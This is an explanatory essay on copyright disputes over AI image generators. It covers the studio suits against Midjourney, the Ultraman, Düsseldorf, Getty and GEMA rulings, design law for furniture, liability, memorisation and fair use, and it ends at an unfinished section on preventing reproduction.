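Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. These suits focus on what the generator produces, while most earlier suits against AI developers were about training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Disney and Universal call Midjourney a "virtual vending machine". They say a subscriber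 who asks for Darth Vader or the Minions in a particular setting gets a high-quality picture of them there. The law firm Ashurst lists other examples from the complaint, including WALL-E, a Stormtrooper, Shrek, and Hiccup and Toothless from *How to Train Your Dragon*.

The federal appeals court that covers California protects a character separately from any one film if the character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, stays recognisable wherever it appears and is especially distinctive. The court set out this test in 2015, when it ruled against a man who built replicas of the Batmobile. Darth Vader would almost certainly pass, so the studios don't need to find a film frame that matches the generated picture. The ruling also matters to product designers because it shows that an object can count as a character.

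Midjourney's main defences don't depend on its Darth Vader looking different from Disney's. It argues that training is fair use, that users generate the outputs, and that the studios never used its takedown procedure for infringing images. It also found dozens of the studios' corporate email addresses among its subscribers, according to *Midjourney files Answer to Disney suit* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025). *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that Midjourney also accuses the studios of "unclean hands" for allegedly copying millions of images without licences.

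The studios' own use of AI might help Midjourney show that unlicensed training is normal in the industry, but it doesn't affect whether an output copies Darth Vader. The takedown argument is also weak, because a takedown removes one image and the same prompt can produce another. The studios want Midjourney to refuse prompts for their characters and screen its outputs, and they point out that it already blocks violence and nudity. According to Georgetown Law, they have asked the court to bar Midjourney from offering its service without such protections.

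No court has yet decided whether Midjourney's outputs infringe copyright. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over all the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that the data must include captions, and that a named person must swear that nothing is missing. The studios' lawyers and experts can then check which of the studios' pictures Midjourney used.

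In February 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman that a website's AI drawing feature had produced. The court held that some of them reproduced the character. Others kept his distinctive features but added new ones, such as long hair, and the court held that these were unlawful too, as unauthorised adaptations.

The court awarded the company that licenses Ultraman in China 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and told the website to stop ordinary prompts from producing images of him. It refused to order the website to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the website was using another company's model.

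### A single photograph

In April 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf ruled on an AI image that a photographer said copied one of her pictures. The photographer, who sells underwater portraits of dogs, had photographed a dog reaching for a red toy. A former business partner uploaded the photograph to an AI program, which turned it into a comic-style picture, and he published the result on his website.

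The program had undoubtedly used her photograph, but the court found no infringement. It held that copyright covered her creative choices, such as framing, perspective, lighting and sharpness, but not the motif of a dog reaching for a toy underwater. The AI picture differed completely from the photograph in perspective, anatomy and dynamics, according to heise online's *AI images in copyright law*.

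A lower court had reached the same result by calling the picture a free adaptation, which German law allows when someone makes a sufficiently different new work. The appeal court rejected that reasoning. D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* explains that only a picture with enough human creative input can count as a new work. The man hadn't shown what creative decisions he made, so his picture probably has no copyright, though it doesn't infringe the photographer's.

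The ruling came in preliminary injunction proceedings, not after a full trial, as Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo* notes. It doesn't make uploading other people's photographs safe in general, because an output that kept the photograph's framing and lighting could still infringe.

A designer who uploads a photograph of a chair has to consider the rights of both the photographer and the chair's designer. A generated picture of the same chair from a new angle and in different light may copy none of the photographer's work but still reproduce the chair designer's.

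The US test for comparing pictures may soon change. In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, the tattoo artist Kat Von D based a tattoo on a photographer's portrait of Miles Davis. A jury found in her favour and the appeals court upheld the verdict, but Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) reports that some of the judges sharply questioned the court's "intrinsic" test, its version of the "total concept and feel" comparison. The same appeals court covers the suits against Midjourney, so a new test could affect them.

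### The look of 104,000 car photographs

EVOX Productions photographs cars for companies that need standard pictures of every model. In July 2026, it sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports EVOX's claim that the generators trained on at least 100,000 of its photographs without permission. EVOX puts the total at about 104,000 and says the photographs were in the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion. EVOX also makes a claim about the images the generators produce.

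In October, Stability AI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look", consisting of white backgrounds, a certain camera height and certain lighting. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) lists several further arguments:

- Users generate the outputs, not Stability AI.
- The training claim is too late, because the model and the datasets had been public since October 2022 and EVOX waited more than three years.
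- A new image without EVOX's watermark isn't an old image from which someone removed the watermark.

Runway and DeviantArt add that they didn't train the model. The hearing is set for 11 January 2027, and the court hasn't ruled on any of this.

Stability AI probably has the better argument about the look. Any catalogue photographer might choose a white background and even lighting, and EVOX doesn't own the design of the cars. EVOX's claim is harder still because a model mainly learns what similar pictures share, as it does with Snoopy, and most of what these photographs share is unprotected. EVOX would have a stronger claim if it could show an output with the same crop, reflections and shadows as a particular photograph. The argument about delay wouldn't necessarily defeat such a claim, because an output made in 2025 would be a new act of copying.

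### Furniture, clothes and buildings

Copyright law treats useful objects differently from pictures, and the rules vary between countries:

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | Copyright if the shape reflects creative choices | Copyright only for "works of artistic craftsmanship" | Copyright for separable decoration, rarely for the shape |
| Clothes | Same test as furniture | Copyright for a drawing or print; a garment must be artistic craftsmanship | Copyright for a fabric print, rarely for the cut |
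| Buildings | Copyright if original | Copyright if original | Copyright for the overall form of buildings designed since December 1990 |

In the US, copyright covers a feature of a useful object only if we can imagine the feature as a separate work of art, a rule the Supreme Court set in a 2017 case about cheerleading uniforms. A flower carved into the back of a chair passes this test, but the outline of the chair usually doesn't.

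British law protects only a fixed list of kinds of work. D Young & Co explains that furniture must show artistic quality and craftsmanship as well as originality, a rule that goes back to the House of Lords decision in *Hensher v Restawile*. Niyompatama and Lapatoura (2025), in *Generative AI in fashion design creation*, think garments can meet this requirement and digital fashion designs could count as graphic works.

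The Ant chair shows how much the country matters. Arne Jacobsen died in 1971, so if the chair qualifies for copyright in the EU, it is protected there until the end of 2041. In the United States, copyright probably doesn't cover its outline. A designer who unknowingly generated the same design might therefore be able to sell the chair in the United States, as long as it didn't infringe a trade mark, but not in the EU.

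The law also treats making a picture of a building differently from constructing it. US law lets anyone make pictures of a building that is visible from a public place, so Dezeen's image of the Guggenheim in Bilbao as a Van Gogh painting wouldn't infringe Frank Gehry's rights in the US. British law has a similar exception, but the rules vary among EU countries. None of these exceptions would let a developer build a second Guggenheim from the picture. Law360's *AI-Powered Architects Must Be Wary Of IP Risks* reports experts' warnings that AI-generated plans that mimic existing designs could infringe copyright.

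### An AI-generated chair under the EU test

The EU's top court set out its copyright test for useful objects in December 2025, in the *Mio* and *konektra* cases about dining tables and a furniture system. It left national courts to decide whether those products infringed.

Suppose a small manufacturer sells an oak chair whose backrest and armrests are a single strip of bent plywood that crosses over itself behind the sitter. A designer then generates a chair with a similar strip. A court would go through roughly these steps:

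1. The manufacturer identifies the creative choices in its chair. The court can't presume that there are any. Austria's Supreme Court took a similar line on proof of copying in February 2026, when the Oberster Gerichtshof (2026) held that a claimant can't just submit a pile of photographs but must name the specific features taken.
2. The court ignores choices that technical or other constraints dictated, such as a seat height of about 45 centimetres.
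3. It also ignores choices that were free but don't reflect the designer's personality. Oak and rounded corners probably belong here. An arrangement of familiar shapes can still be creative.
4. If the manufacturer's designer took inspiration from an earlier chair, copyright covers only what that designer added. Many older chairs have armrests that flow into the back, so only the crossing may be left.
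5. The court looks for what is left in the generated chair and asks whether it is recognisable there.
6. If it is, the court considers whether the second chair is an independent creation, which wouldn't infringe.

Under the fifth step, a chair that looks quite different overall can still count as a copy. Wolters Kluwer's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art* explains that the court held that even a relatively minor part of a work can be enough.

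A registered design depends on overall impression instead, and the person whose impression counts is an informed user, meaning someone who knows that kind of product well. The two rights can therefore lead to opposite results. Suppose the generator produces two chairs:

| Feature of the original | Does copyright cover it? | Chair A | Chair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 45 centimetres high | No | Same | Same |
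| Oak, with rounded corners | Probably not | Thick upholstery | Same |
| Slim outline on four thin legs | Probably not, if many chairs have it | Squat, on a metal pedestal | Same |
| Plywood strip that crosses behind the sitter | Yes, if the designer came up with it | Same | Strip doesn't cross |
| **Likely result** | | **Infringes copyright but not the registered design** | **May infringe the registered design but not copyright** |

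A designer who checks only whether two chairs look alike as a whole could miss the problem with Chair A. Changing a generated chair's colour, legs and material doesn't help if the crossing strip stays. Before the ruling, Niyompatama and Lapatoura wrote that a designer could modify an infringing output until it became a new, non-infringing design. That is still possible, but the designer has to change the parts that make the output infringing.

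An EU design registration lasts up to 25 years and a US design patent lasts 15, so most famous twentieth-century furniture no longer has this protection. For newer products, the owner of an EU design has since May 2025 been able to object before manufacture, when someone creates or shares a file of the design so that a product can be made from it. This could apply to a designer who turns a generated picture into a 3D model for a factory.

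The weakest part of the EU test is recognition, because the court didn't say who has to recognise the copied elements. Rosati's *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment* (2025) points out that an interior designer, a layperson and an AI model trained on hundreds of thousands of furniture designs would each recognise different things. The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* reports that the court's later ruling on pastiche referred to a person familiar with the existing work, which may help. If courts use the same standard for furniture, a chair could infringe even if the person who generated it had never seen the original.

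The Düsseldorf appeal court relied on the new test in the diving dog case, and a lower court in the same city had already applied it to a product. According to Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf*, the lower court held in December 2025 that copyright protects the body of the Stratocaster guitar, designed in 1954, and ordered a Chinese company to stop selling near-identical replicas. It was a default judgment, so nobody argued the company's side.

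### Is the user or the provider liable?

A company that manufactures and sells an infringing chair is liable for it, whatever software drew the chair. The harder question is whether the provider of the image generator is liable too. US copyright law has three routes:

- Direct liability falls on whoever makes or sells the copy.
- Contributory liability falls on someone who intentionally helps another person infringe.
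- Vicarious liability falls on someone who could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it.

Midjourney says its users make the images. It can cite a 2008 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that customers, not the cable company, made the copies when they recorded programmes on the company's servers. But those customers chose a particular programme to copy. Someone who types "Darth Vader" supplies only a name, and Midjourney's model adds the helmet, mask and cape.

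The argument that the user makes the copy is strongest when the user uploads a picture and asks for a variation. In tests by He and colleagues, the prompt "videogame, plumber" produced Mario, and the argument is weakest in cases like this because the user may not have wanted Mario.

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court made contributory liability harder to prove. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox, which continued to serve customers it knew were sharing pirated music. The court held that this knowledge wasn't enough to make Cox liable. *Getting Online Copyright Right* explains that a provider is now liable only if it actively induced the infringement or if its service was "tailored to infringement". Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a tailored service as one with no substantial lawful uses.

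Midjourney has lawful uses, so the dispute is about whether it encouraged infringement. In July 2026, Midjourney asked the judge to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim as a matter of law, a strategy that had already worked for OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026).

The studios reply that the Cox ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They also say that Midjourney's motion doesn't address vicarious liability (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). Midjourney answers that the studios have shown nothing like the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports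 of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)). The judge had not decided the motion by mid-October.

The studios' best support for claiming that Midjourney encouraged infringement is probably their allegation that it used their characters to advertise its service. Their complaint that it failed to install filters is weaker after Cox, because failing to prevent infringement isn't the same as encouraging it.

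The direct and vicarious claims would remain even if Midjourney won this motion. Its filters for violence and nudity help the studios show control, because they suggest that it could also block Darth Vader. Profit may be harder to show, because an appeals court found at an earlier stage of the Cox case that the company's flat monthly fees didn't prove that it profited from piracy. Midjourney also sells subscriptions, so the studios would need evidence that people subscribe partly to get pictures of their characters.

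Chinese courts have held providers liable both directly and for contributing to users' infringement. The Guangzhou court held the website directly responsible for the Ultraman pictures. In a second Ultraman case, which a Hangzhou appeal court decided in December 2024, users of a platform had uploaded pictures of the character, trained LoRA add-ons on them and shared the add-ons. The platform hadn't chosen the pictures, but the courts held that it had contributed to the infringement because it should have noticed such a famous character and didn't take adequate steps to prevent the copying. Under the US rule after Cox, a platform would not be contributorily liable merely because it should have noticed the infringement.

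### Copying without knowing it

A person can infringe copyright in the United States without meaning to. In 1976, a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from an older song. Harrison had heard that song, though, while a designer who generates an Ant may never have seen one.

Not knowing about the earlier chair probably doesn't protect the designer if the model copied it. Suppose a furniture company buys a sketch from a freelancer who secretly traced it from a competitor's catalogue. If copyright covers what the freelancer took, the company infringes when it sells the product, even if it knew nothing about the tracing. A court could treat an image generator like the freelancer. Infringement would then depend on whether the generated chair derives from the earlier one.

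To show this, a US claimant would normally start with access. US law has no general presumption that a model had access to every picture online, and Debevoise reports that the appeals court covering California recently made access harder to allege in cases involving social media. Finding a photograph of the chair in the training set would be much better evidence. The studios will be able to search Midjourney's data for such evidence, but a small furniture maker may not be able to afford the lawsuit needed to do the same.

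Even then, access proves less than it does for a person. If a designer owned three books on chairs, finding the Ant in one of them would be a meaningful clue. A training set with hundreds of millions of pictures probably includes most well-known chairs, so nearly every famous manufacturer could prove access. The case would then depend mainly on how similar the designs are, and the same appeals court held in 2020 that strong proof of access doesn't reduce the similarity required. An unusual feature, such as the crossing plywood strip, would be much better evidence of copying than three legs and a curved back.

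Defendants might argue that the generator could have produced the chair without the original. According to Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for*, a US court rejected a related argument in *Vedros v. Sterling Group*, where the defendant claimed in effect that a photograph shouldn't have copyright because AI could have made something similar. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view of human designers. It held that the mere possibility of a similar creation is no reason to refuse protection, and that a court has to determine whether an independent creation actually exists.

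The EU's unregistered design right raises the problem most directly. It arises automatically when a company first shows a product to the public there and lasts three years, which makes it useful for fashion, but it covers only copying. A later design doesn't count as a copy if it is the independent work of a designer "who may be reasonably thought not to be familiar with" the earlier one. A designer who generates a coat with an image model may be unfamiliar with a coat from last year's collections, even if the model was trained on photographs of it. If a court considered only what the designer knew, the designer would not be liable. But the court might also decide that a coat drawn by such a model isn't the designer's independent work.

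## Whether the model is itself a copy, and whether training on designs is lawful

An infringing picture from an image generator is one copy, but if the model itself is a copy of a photograph, every download makes another, even if no one ever generates the photograph. A million downloads of a model that had memorised a hundred photographs would make a hundred million copies. Blocking prompts wouldn't solve this, because the copies would be in the model file. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which could force a developer to retrain the model.

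### Whether memorised works are in the model

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* that a model is a copy of any work it has memorised. By their definition, a model has memorised a training image if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that particular image. Memorisation happens during training, and an output that repeats the image only shows that it has happened. They compare this to papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. The text was still in the scrolls when nobody could unroll them without destroying them, and researchers have recently read some of it with scans and machine learning.

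US law counts an object as a copy if people can perceive the work in it with the help of a machine, including by methods "later developed". A common objection is that a model's weights are only numbers, and nobody could ever see a picture in them, but Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the same is true of a JPEG.

In 2023, after The New York Times accused OpenAI's models of memorising its articles, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that the Times should sue the toothpick company. He argued that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length into binary and then into English, you can find any Times article. But you would already need to know the article to choose the measurement that spells it out, so the article's text comes from the instructions rather than from the toothpick.

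The toothpick argument works less well for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" has 15 characters, while the compressed picture it produces has 16,384 numbers. The starting noise can't supply the missing detail, because different noise produces the same photograph. Nearly all the information about the photograph must therefore come from the model. The argument works better when a user uploads a picture and gets much the same picture back, since the user supplied the information.

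The law blog TechnoLlama gives a better reply in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which points out that authors have an exclusive right over reproduction, not memorisation. Otherwise, you could be sued for learning a poem by heart. On this view, the owner of a memorised picture has a claim once the model outputs it, and the model never outputs most of the pictures in its training set.

Comparing a model to a person who has memorized a poem is weak, because nobody can download a person's memory. But Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that a model can be a copy without infringing. US courts have often excused copies that stay inside a computer system and never reach a user, and Cooper and Grimmelmann think it is better to defend a model as fair use than to deny that it contains copies.

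Their definition fits photographs better than designs. A model that has learned the Ant chair from a hundred photographs may be unable to reproduce any of them, in which case it hasn't memorised a training image. But if copyright covers the chair, the protected work is the chair's form, and the model can draw that. A court that asked whether the *work* is in the model could therefore find far more copies, especially of famous characters, than a researcher looking for training images.

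### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty had dropped most of its original case against Stability AI by the end of the London trial in June 2025. It dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that Stability AI trained the model in the UK, and UK copyright covers only acts that take place there. It dropped its claim about outputs because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them. TechnoLlama describes the situation as ironic, because British law has so few exceptions for commercial training that developers train elsewhere, and British copyright owners then can't sue them in the UK for it.

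Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing the model:

1. UK law forbids a business to import or distribute an "infringing copy" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is one.
2. An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.
3. Making the weights involved storing Getty's photographs, which would have infringed copyright in the UK.
4. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, even if they contain no photographs.

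Smith, the judge, agreed with Getty that an article can be an electronic file with no physical form, but she rejected its claim that the model was an infringing copy. She held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and the model's weights had never held Getty's photographs. In a 2004 case about Sony games, a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second in which it held the game's data.

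A furniture maker abroad might photocopy a whole British catalogue without permission, study it and design a chair that resembles nothing in it. Getty's reading might require a court to treat the chair as an infringing copy if the photocopying was part of making it. Smith found such analogies more controversial than helpful, but this one shows why she required the article itself to be a copy. Getty's worry was also reasonable, since a company could do all its copying abroad and then sell the results in Britain.

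The ruling leaves open whether image models can contain copies of their training images. The technical experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of training images. But Getty didn't claim that the weights contained any of its photographs, and Smith had no evidence that the model had memorised one.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Some versions of Stable Diffusion generated new pictures with imitations of the Getty and iStock watermarks. Smith found infringement based on three images from versions 1 and 2, and called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She had no evidence that anyone in the UK had produced a watermark with the later versions.

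The watermarks are good evidence of how a model learns a recurring design. Stability AI admitted that a large image collection from which it drew training data included about 12.3 million Getty pictures, and Getty's website puts the same mark on every picture a customer hasn't paid for. The model learned the mark much as it learns a recurring character such as Snoopy. A watermark on a new picture therefore shows that the developer trained on Getty's pictures, but not which of them influenced that output.

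### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London ruling, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued over lyrics by nine well-known authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports GEMA's argument that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple prompts.

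The court held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics twice, once in the model and once in the chatbot's answers. It did not matter that the model held the lyrics only as probability values spread over many weights. According to CMS, it was enough that the model could produce them in recognisable form. The court granted most of GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

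OpenAI also relied on a German exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully available works to analyse them automatically. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court accepted that the exception covers copying works to build a training set, but not the training that fixed the lyrics in the model. In 2024, a Hamburg court had similarly allowed LAION to download a photographer's picture for a training set, under a related exception for scientific research.

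### Do the two rulings conflict?

The law firm De Bandt thinks the Munich approach "contrasts sharply" with the English one. The results do, but the two courts had different evidence and answered different questions:

| | Getty Images v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did the claimant say the model contained its works? | No | Yes |
| Evidence that the model had memorised those works | None | It output large parts of the lyrics |
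| What the court had to decide | Whether a model is an "infringing copy" because its developer made copies during training | Whether memorised lyrics in a model are reproductions |
| Answer | No | Yes |

Smith and the Munich court don't disagree much about the technology either. Smith described the weights as the product of learned patterns, and the Munich court described the lyrics as probability values. Both descriptions can be true of a memorised photograph, since a model can store a photograph as a pattern unique to it.

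They might agree on the law if they had the same evidence. UK law defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and Smith held that an intangible file can be an infringing copy. If Getty had shown that a simple prompt made Stable Diffusion output one of its photographs, it would have a good argument, based on Smith's own reasoning, that the weights contained a copy. The legal disagreement is between Smith and Getty, over whether a model that contains no copy of a work can still be an infringing copy.

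The Munich court's reasoning should extend to images. Some versions of Stable Diffusion output particular photographs in response to short prompts, and a court that accepts probability values scattered through a model as a copy of a song has little reason to decide differently about a photograph. But GEMA had a text it could compare word for word. An illustrator whose work influenced a model but doesn't reappear in its output has no equivalent evidence, so the ruling would help only the few whose pictures a model has memorised.

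#### The appeals and the Google case

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because no UK court had considered the question before and the answer could affect other intangible products, such as software (CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*). She refused Stability AI permission to appeal the trade mark findings, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Judgments in such appeals often come weeks or months after the hearing.

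According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a key question is whether an infringing copy must store a copy of the work. If Getty wins, a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy of every unlicensed photograph in its training set, including those that had almost no effect on the weights. Stability AI could also win for a different reason. It argued at trial that an "article" must be a physical object, and Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that parliamentary debates from the 1980s might lead the appeal judges to the same result for different reasons.

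Even if Getty won, developers could avoid the rule on imports by keeping their weights private, as Midjourney does. Smith found that UK users had downloaded some versions of Stable Diffusion, perhaps millions of times, and that a download counts as an import. But people who use the model through a website import nothing, because the weights stay on a server abroad. The companies that publish their weights would therefore carry most of the legal risk, even though theirs are the only weights that outside researchers can examine for copies.

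The Munich judgment was not final when the court announced it, and OpenAI could appeal to the city's Higher Regional Court. The question may also go to the EU's top court, which already has a similar case from Hungary. In that case, the news publisher Like Company sued Google over a chatbot's answers based on one of the publisher's articles. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot reproduces the works it is trained on, and whether the text and data mining exception covers that.

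An adviser to the EU court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. The opinion matters most for outputs because it weakens the argument that only the user makes the copy. A generated picture of Darth Vader would raise the same issue, though press publishers in the EU have a special right over their articles that illustrators don't have.

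### The artists' case in the United States

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* argue both that training copied their works and that the model contains copies. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick let their copyright claims go ahead against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. He held that storing a work as a mathematical representation doesn't by itself rule out a copy. The artists had quoted Stability AI's chief executive, who described the model as a compressed version of 100,000 gigabytes of images that could recreate any of them. The model file is too small for this boast to be literally true, but at that stage a judge has to assume that the facts a claimant plausibly alleges are true.

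Orrick dismissed claims about removed copyright notices and DeviantArt's terms of service, but let claims under US trade mark law proceed against Midjourney. Midjourney's chief executive had published a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles the program could imitate.

PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the main hearing in the case will now take place on 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued. Orrick will then consider whether he can decide any claims without a trial and whether the artists can represent a larger group. He has not set a trial date, but he wrote that he does "not expect to grant any further continuances."

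Evidence of memorisation may make it harder for artists as a group to argue that the model is itself a copy. Every artist in the training set can make the same complaint about training, but they have to show picture by picture that the weights contain a copy. Researchers who searched Stable Diffusion for near-copies found about a hundred, so that claim might suit only a small part of the group. The artists could try to show that models store protected parts of many more works, such as characters, but they would need evidence of that too.

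### Fair use and image training

Stability AI and the other defendants can still argue that any copying was fair use. No ruling has applied the four factors to a general image generator after a full look at the evidence, so the best guides are the Copyright Office's May 2025 report, which doesn't bind courts, and three rulings about text:

| Case | Training material | What the system does | Result |
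|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Books | Generates text | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books wasn't |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Books | Generates text | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of market harm |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, September 2026 | 2,243 summaries of legal points | Finds passages in court opinions | Not fair use |

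ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on headnotes, which are summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters wrote for the company's research service, Westlaw. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) calls the resulting case the first AI-training copyright case that a US appeals court has decided. The decision is binding only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and the court distinguished the tool from generative AI.

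The case still matters to designers because ROSS lost even though its tool showed users passages from court opinions, not the headnotes. A developer therefore can't assume that training is lawful just because the outputs don't resemble anything in the training set.

#### Purpose

The first factor is whether the new use has a different purpose from the original. The Supreme Court's main recent decision on this came in 2023, when it held that the factor weighed against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who also licensed her photographs to magazines.

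In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup called the use of books for training "exceedingly transformative". The Copyright Office was more cautious. It thought training on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, but only modestly so if the model makes the same kind of work for the same audience. It gave the example of a model trained on sound recordings, which competes with the originals if it generates new songs but has a different purpose if it removes unwanted noise from recordings.

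This is bad news for many image generators. A language model trained on novels can do things novels don't, such as answer questions and write code, but a model trained on illustrations mostly makes illustrations. A designer might use one to see how a chair would look in a client's room, which a stock photograph can't show. But a company that generates a picture for its brochure instead of licensing one from Getty is using the model as a substitute for Getty's service, which is close to what happened to Thomson Reuters.

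Alsup's ruling against pirated books applies less easily to image models, because their developers mostly collected pictures that the owners had displayed on ordinary websites. Collecting the Getty pictures is harder to defend, since anyone can see from the watermark that the full version costs money.

#### Nature of the work

Illustrations and artistic photographs are creative, so this factor usually favours their makers, as it favoured the authors in the two book cases. It favours the makers of plain product photographs less. Courts rarely give the factor much weight.

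In the US, a product designer's claim may fail before a court considers fair use. US copyright rarely covers a chair's outline, so training on a catalogue picture usually infringes the photographer's rights at most. In the EU, copyright may protect the chair itself, so a developer may need an exception for the chair as well as for the photograph.

Registered design law doesn't fill this gap. The EU rule on design files covers files that someone shares so that the product can be made. That hardly describes a general image model that happens to have learned the Ant chair, although it might describe a LoRA add-on trained on one manufacturer's chairs.

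#### Amount

Developers copy whole pictures, which normally counts against fair use. Courts may excuse this if the purpose requires it, and a model can't learn much about composition from the corner of a photograph. Courts also consider how much of the work reaches the public. The plaintiffs in the Anthropic case didn't allege that its chatbot had given users infringing copies of their books. In the Meta case, experts couldn't get the company's model to produce more than 50 words in a row from any of the plaintiffs' books.

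Image companies would find it harder to show this, because a generator that outputs a memorised photograph gives the user nearly all of it, whereas fifty words are a tiny part of a novel. Studios could also point to recognisable characters, which appear in outputs far more often than near-copies do. The Copyright Office treated measures that stop such outputs as a point in the developer's favour, so two companies that trained on the same pictures could get different legal outcomes if only one used such measures.

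#### Effect on the market

Outputs that copy a picture can replace sales of it, and nobody disputes that this counts as market harm. Lost licence fees are more disputed. Suppose an illustrator would have charged $10 for permission to train on a picture. She has lost $10 only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. Alsup and Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, both refused to count such fees for this reason. The trial judge in the ROSS case did count harm to a potential market for training data, and the Copyright Office would count it where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

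Image companies have good evidence of such a market. In 2023, Getty launched a generator trained on its own licensed pictures, as Smith notes. This makes it harder for a developer to say that licensing is impossible, though it doesn't remove the circularity. Licensing may be practical for a photo agency with millions of pictures and still impractical for individual illustrators, as Lemley and Casey argued.

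### Market dilution

Chhabria gave more weight to market dilution, the harm from a flood of competing works even if none of them copies anything. The Copyright Office admitted that it was entering new territory when it endorsed the idea.

The legal argument starts from the wording of the fourth factor, which concerns the effect of the use on the market for the original work. The use here is the copying for training, so the harm can come from whatever that copying makes possible. Meta still won because the authors presented hardly any evidence of dilution, but Chhabria suggested that better-prepared authors would often win.

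Alsup had rejected much the same argument two days before. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books, and said copyright law doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time.

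Critics also worry that dilution would protect style indirectly. Hollie Mengert can't sue another illustrator for working in her style, but she would gain some control over that style if every generated picture in it counted as harm to her market. Supporters reply that dilution only weakens a defence for someone who has already copied her pictures to train a model, and so creates no new right. A human illustrator who learned by looking at her pictures would need no defence.

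It is harder to show that the copying causes the harm, since a general image model would compete with Mengert almost as well if it hadn't been trained on her pictures. Courts partly avoid this problem by asking what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, so the right comparison is with a world where no company trains on pictures without permission. But that world could still have image generators trained on licensed and public-domain pictures.

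Suppose an illustrator sold 100 pictures a year before image generators and now sells 60. If generators trained only with permission would have reduced her sales to 70, then unlicensed training accounts for 10 of the 40 lost sales. A court would need to estimate how many pictures she would have sold if all generators were licensed, and the Cornell model, trained only on Creative Commons pictures, suggests the number might be close to 60. But a licensed generator might cost more to use or be worse at imitating living artists, in which case she would have kept more of her sales.

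Dilution is probably easier to prove for images than for books. Chhabria expected it to harm typical romance and spy novels more than the work of well-known authors, whose readers want that specific author. A company that needs a picture of an oak chair for its website rarely cares who took it, so stock photographers may have the best evidence of lost sales. They also tend to have the thinnest copyrights, so they would struggle to win a case about any single output.

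## Whether close reproduction can be prevented

Developers can prevent most near-copies and some partial copies. Reproduction of characters is harder to prevent, and reproduction of styles is harder still, because a model learns them from hundreds or thousands of different pictures. Methods of prevention change the training set, the generation process, the trained weights, or the prompts and outputs.

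### Changing the training set

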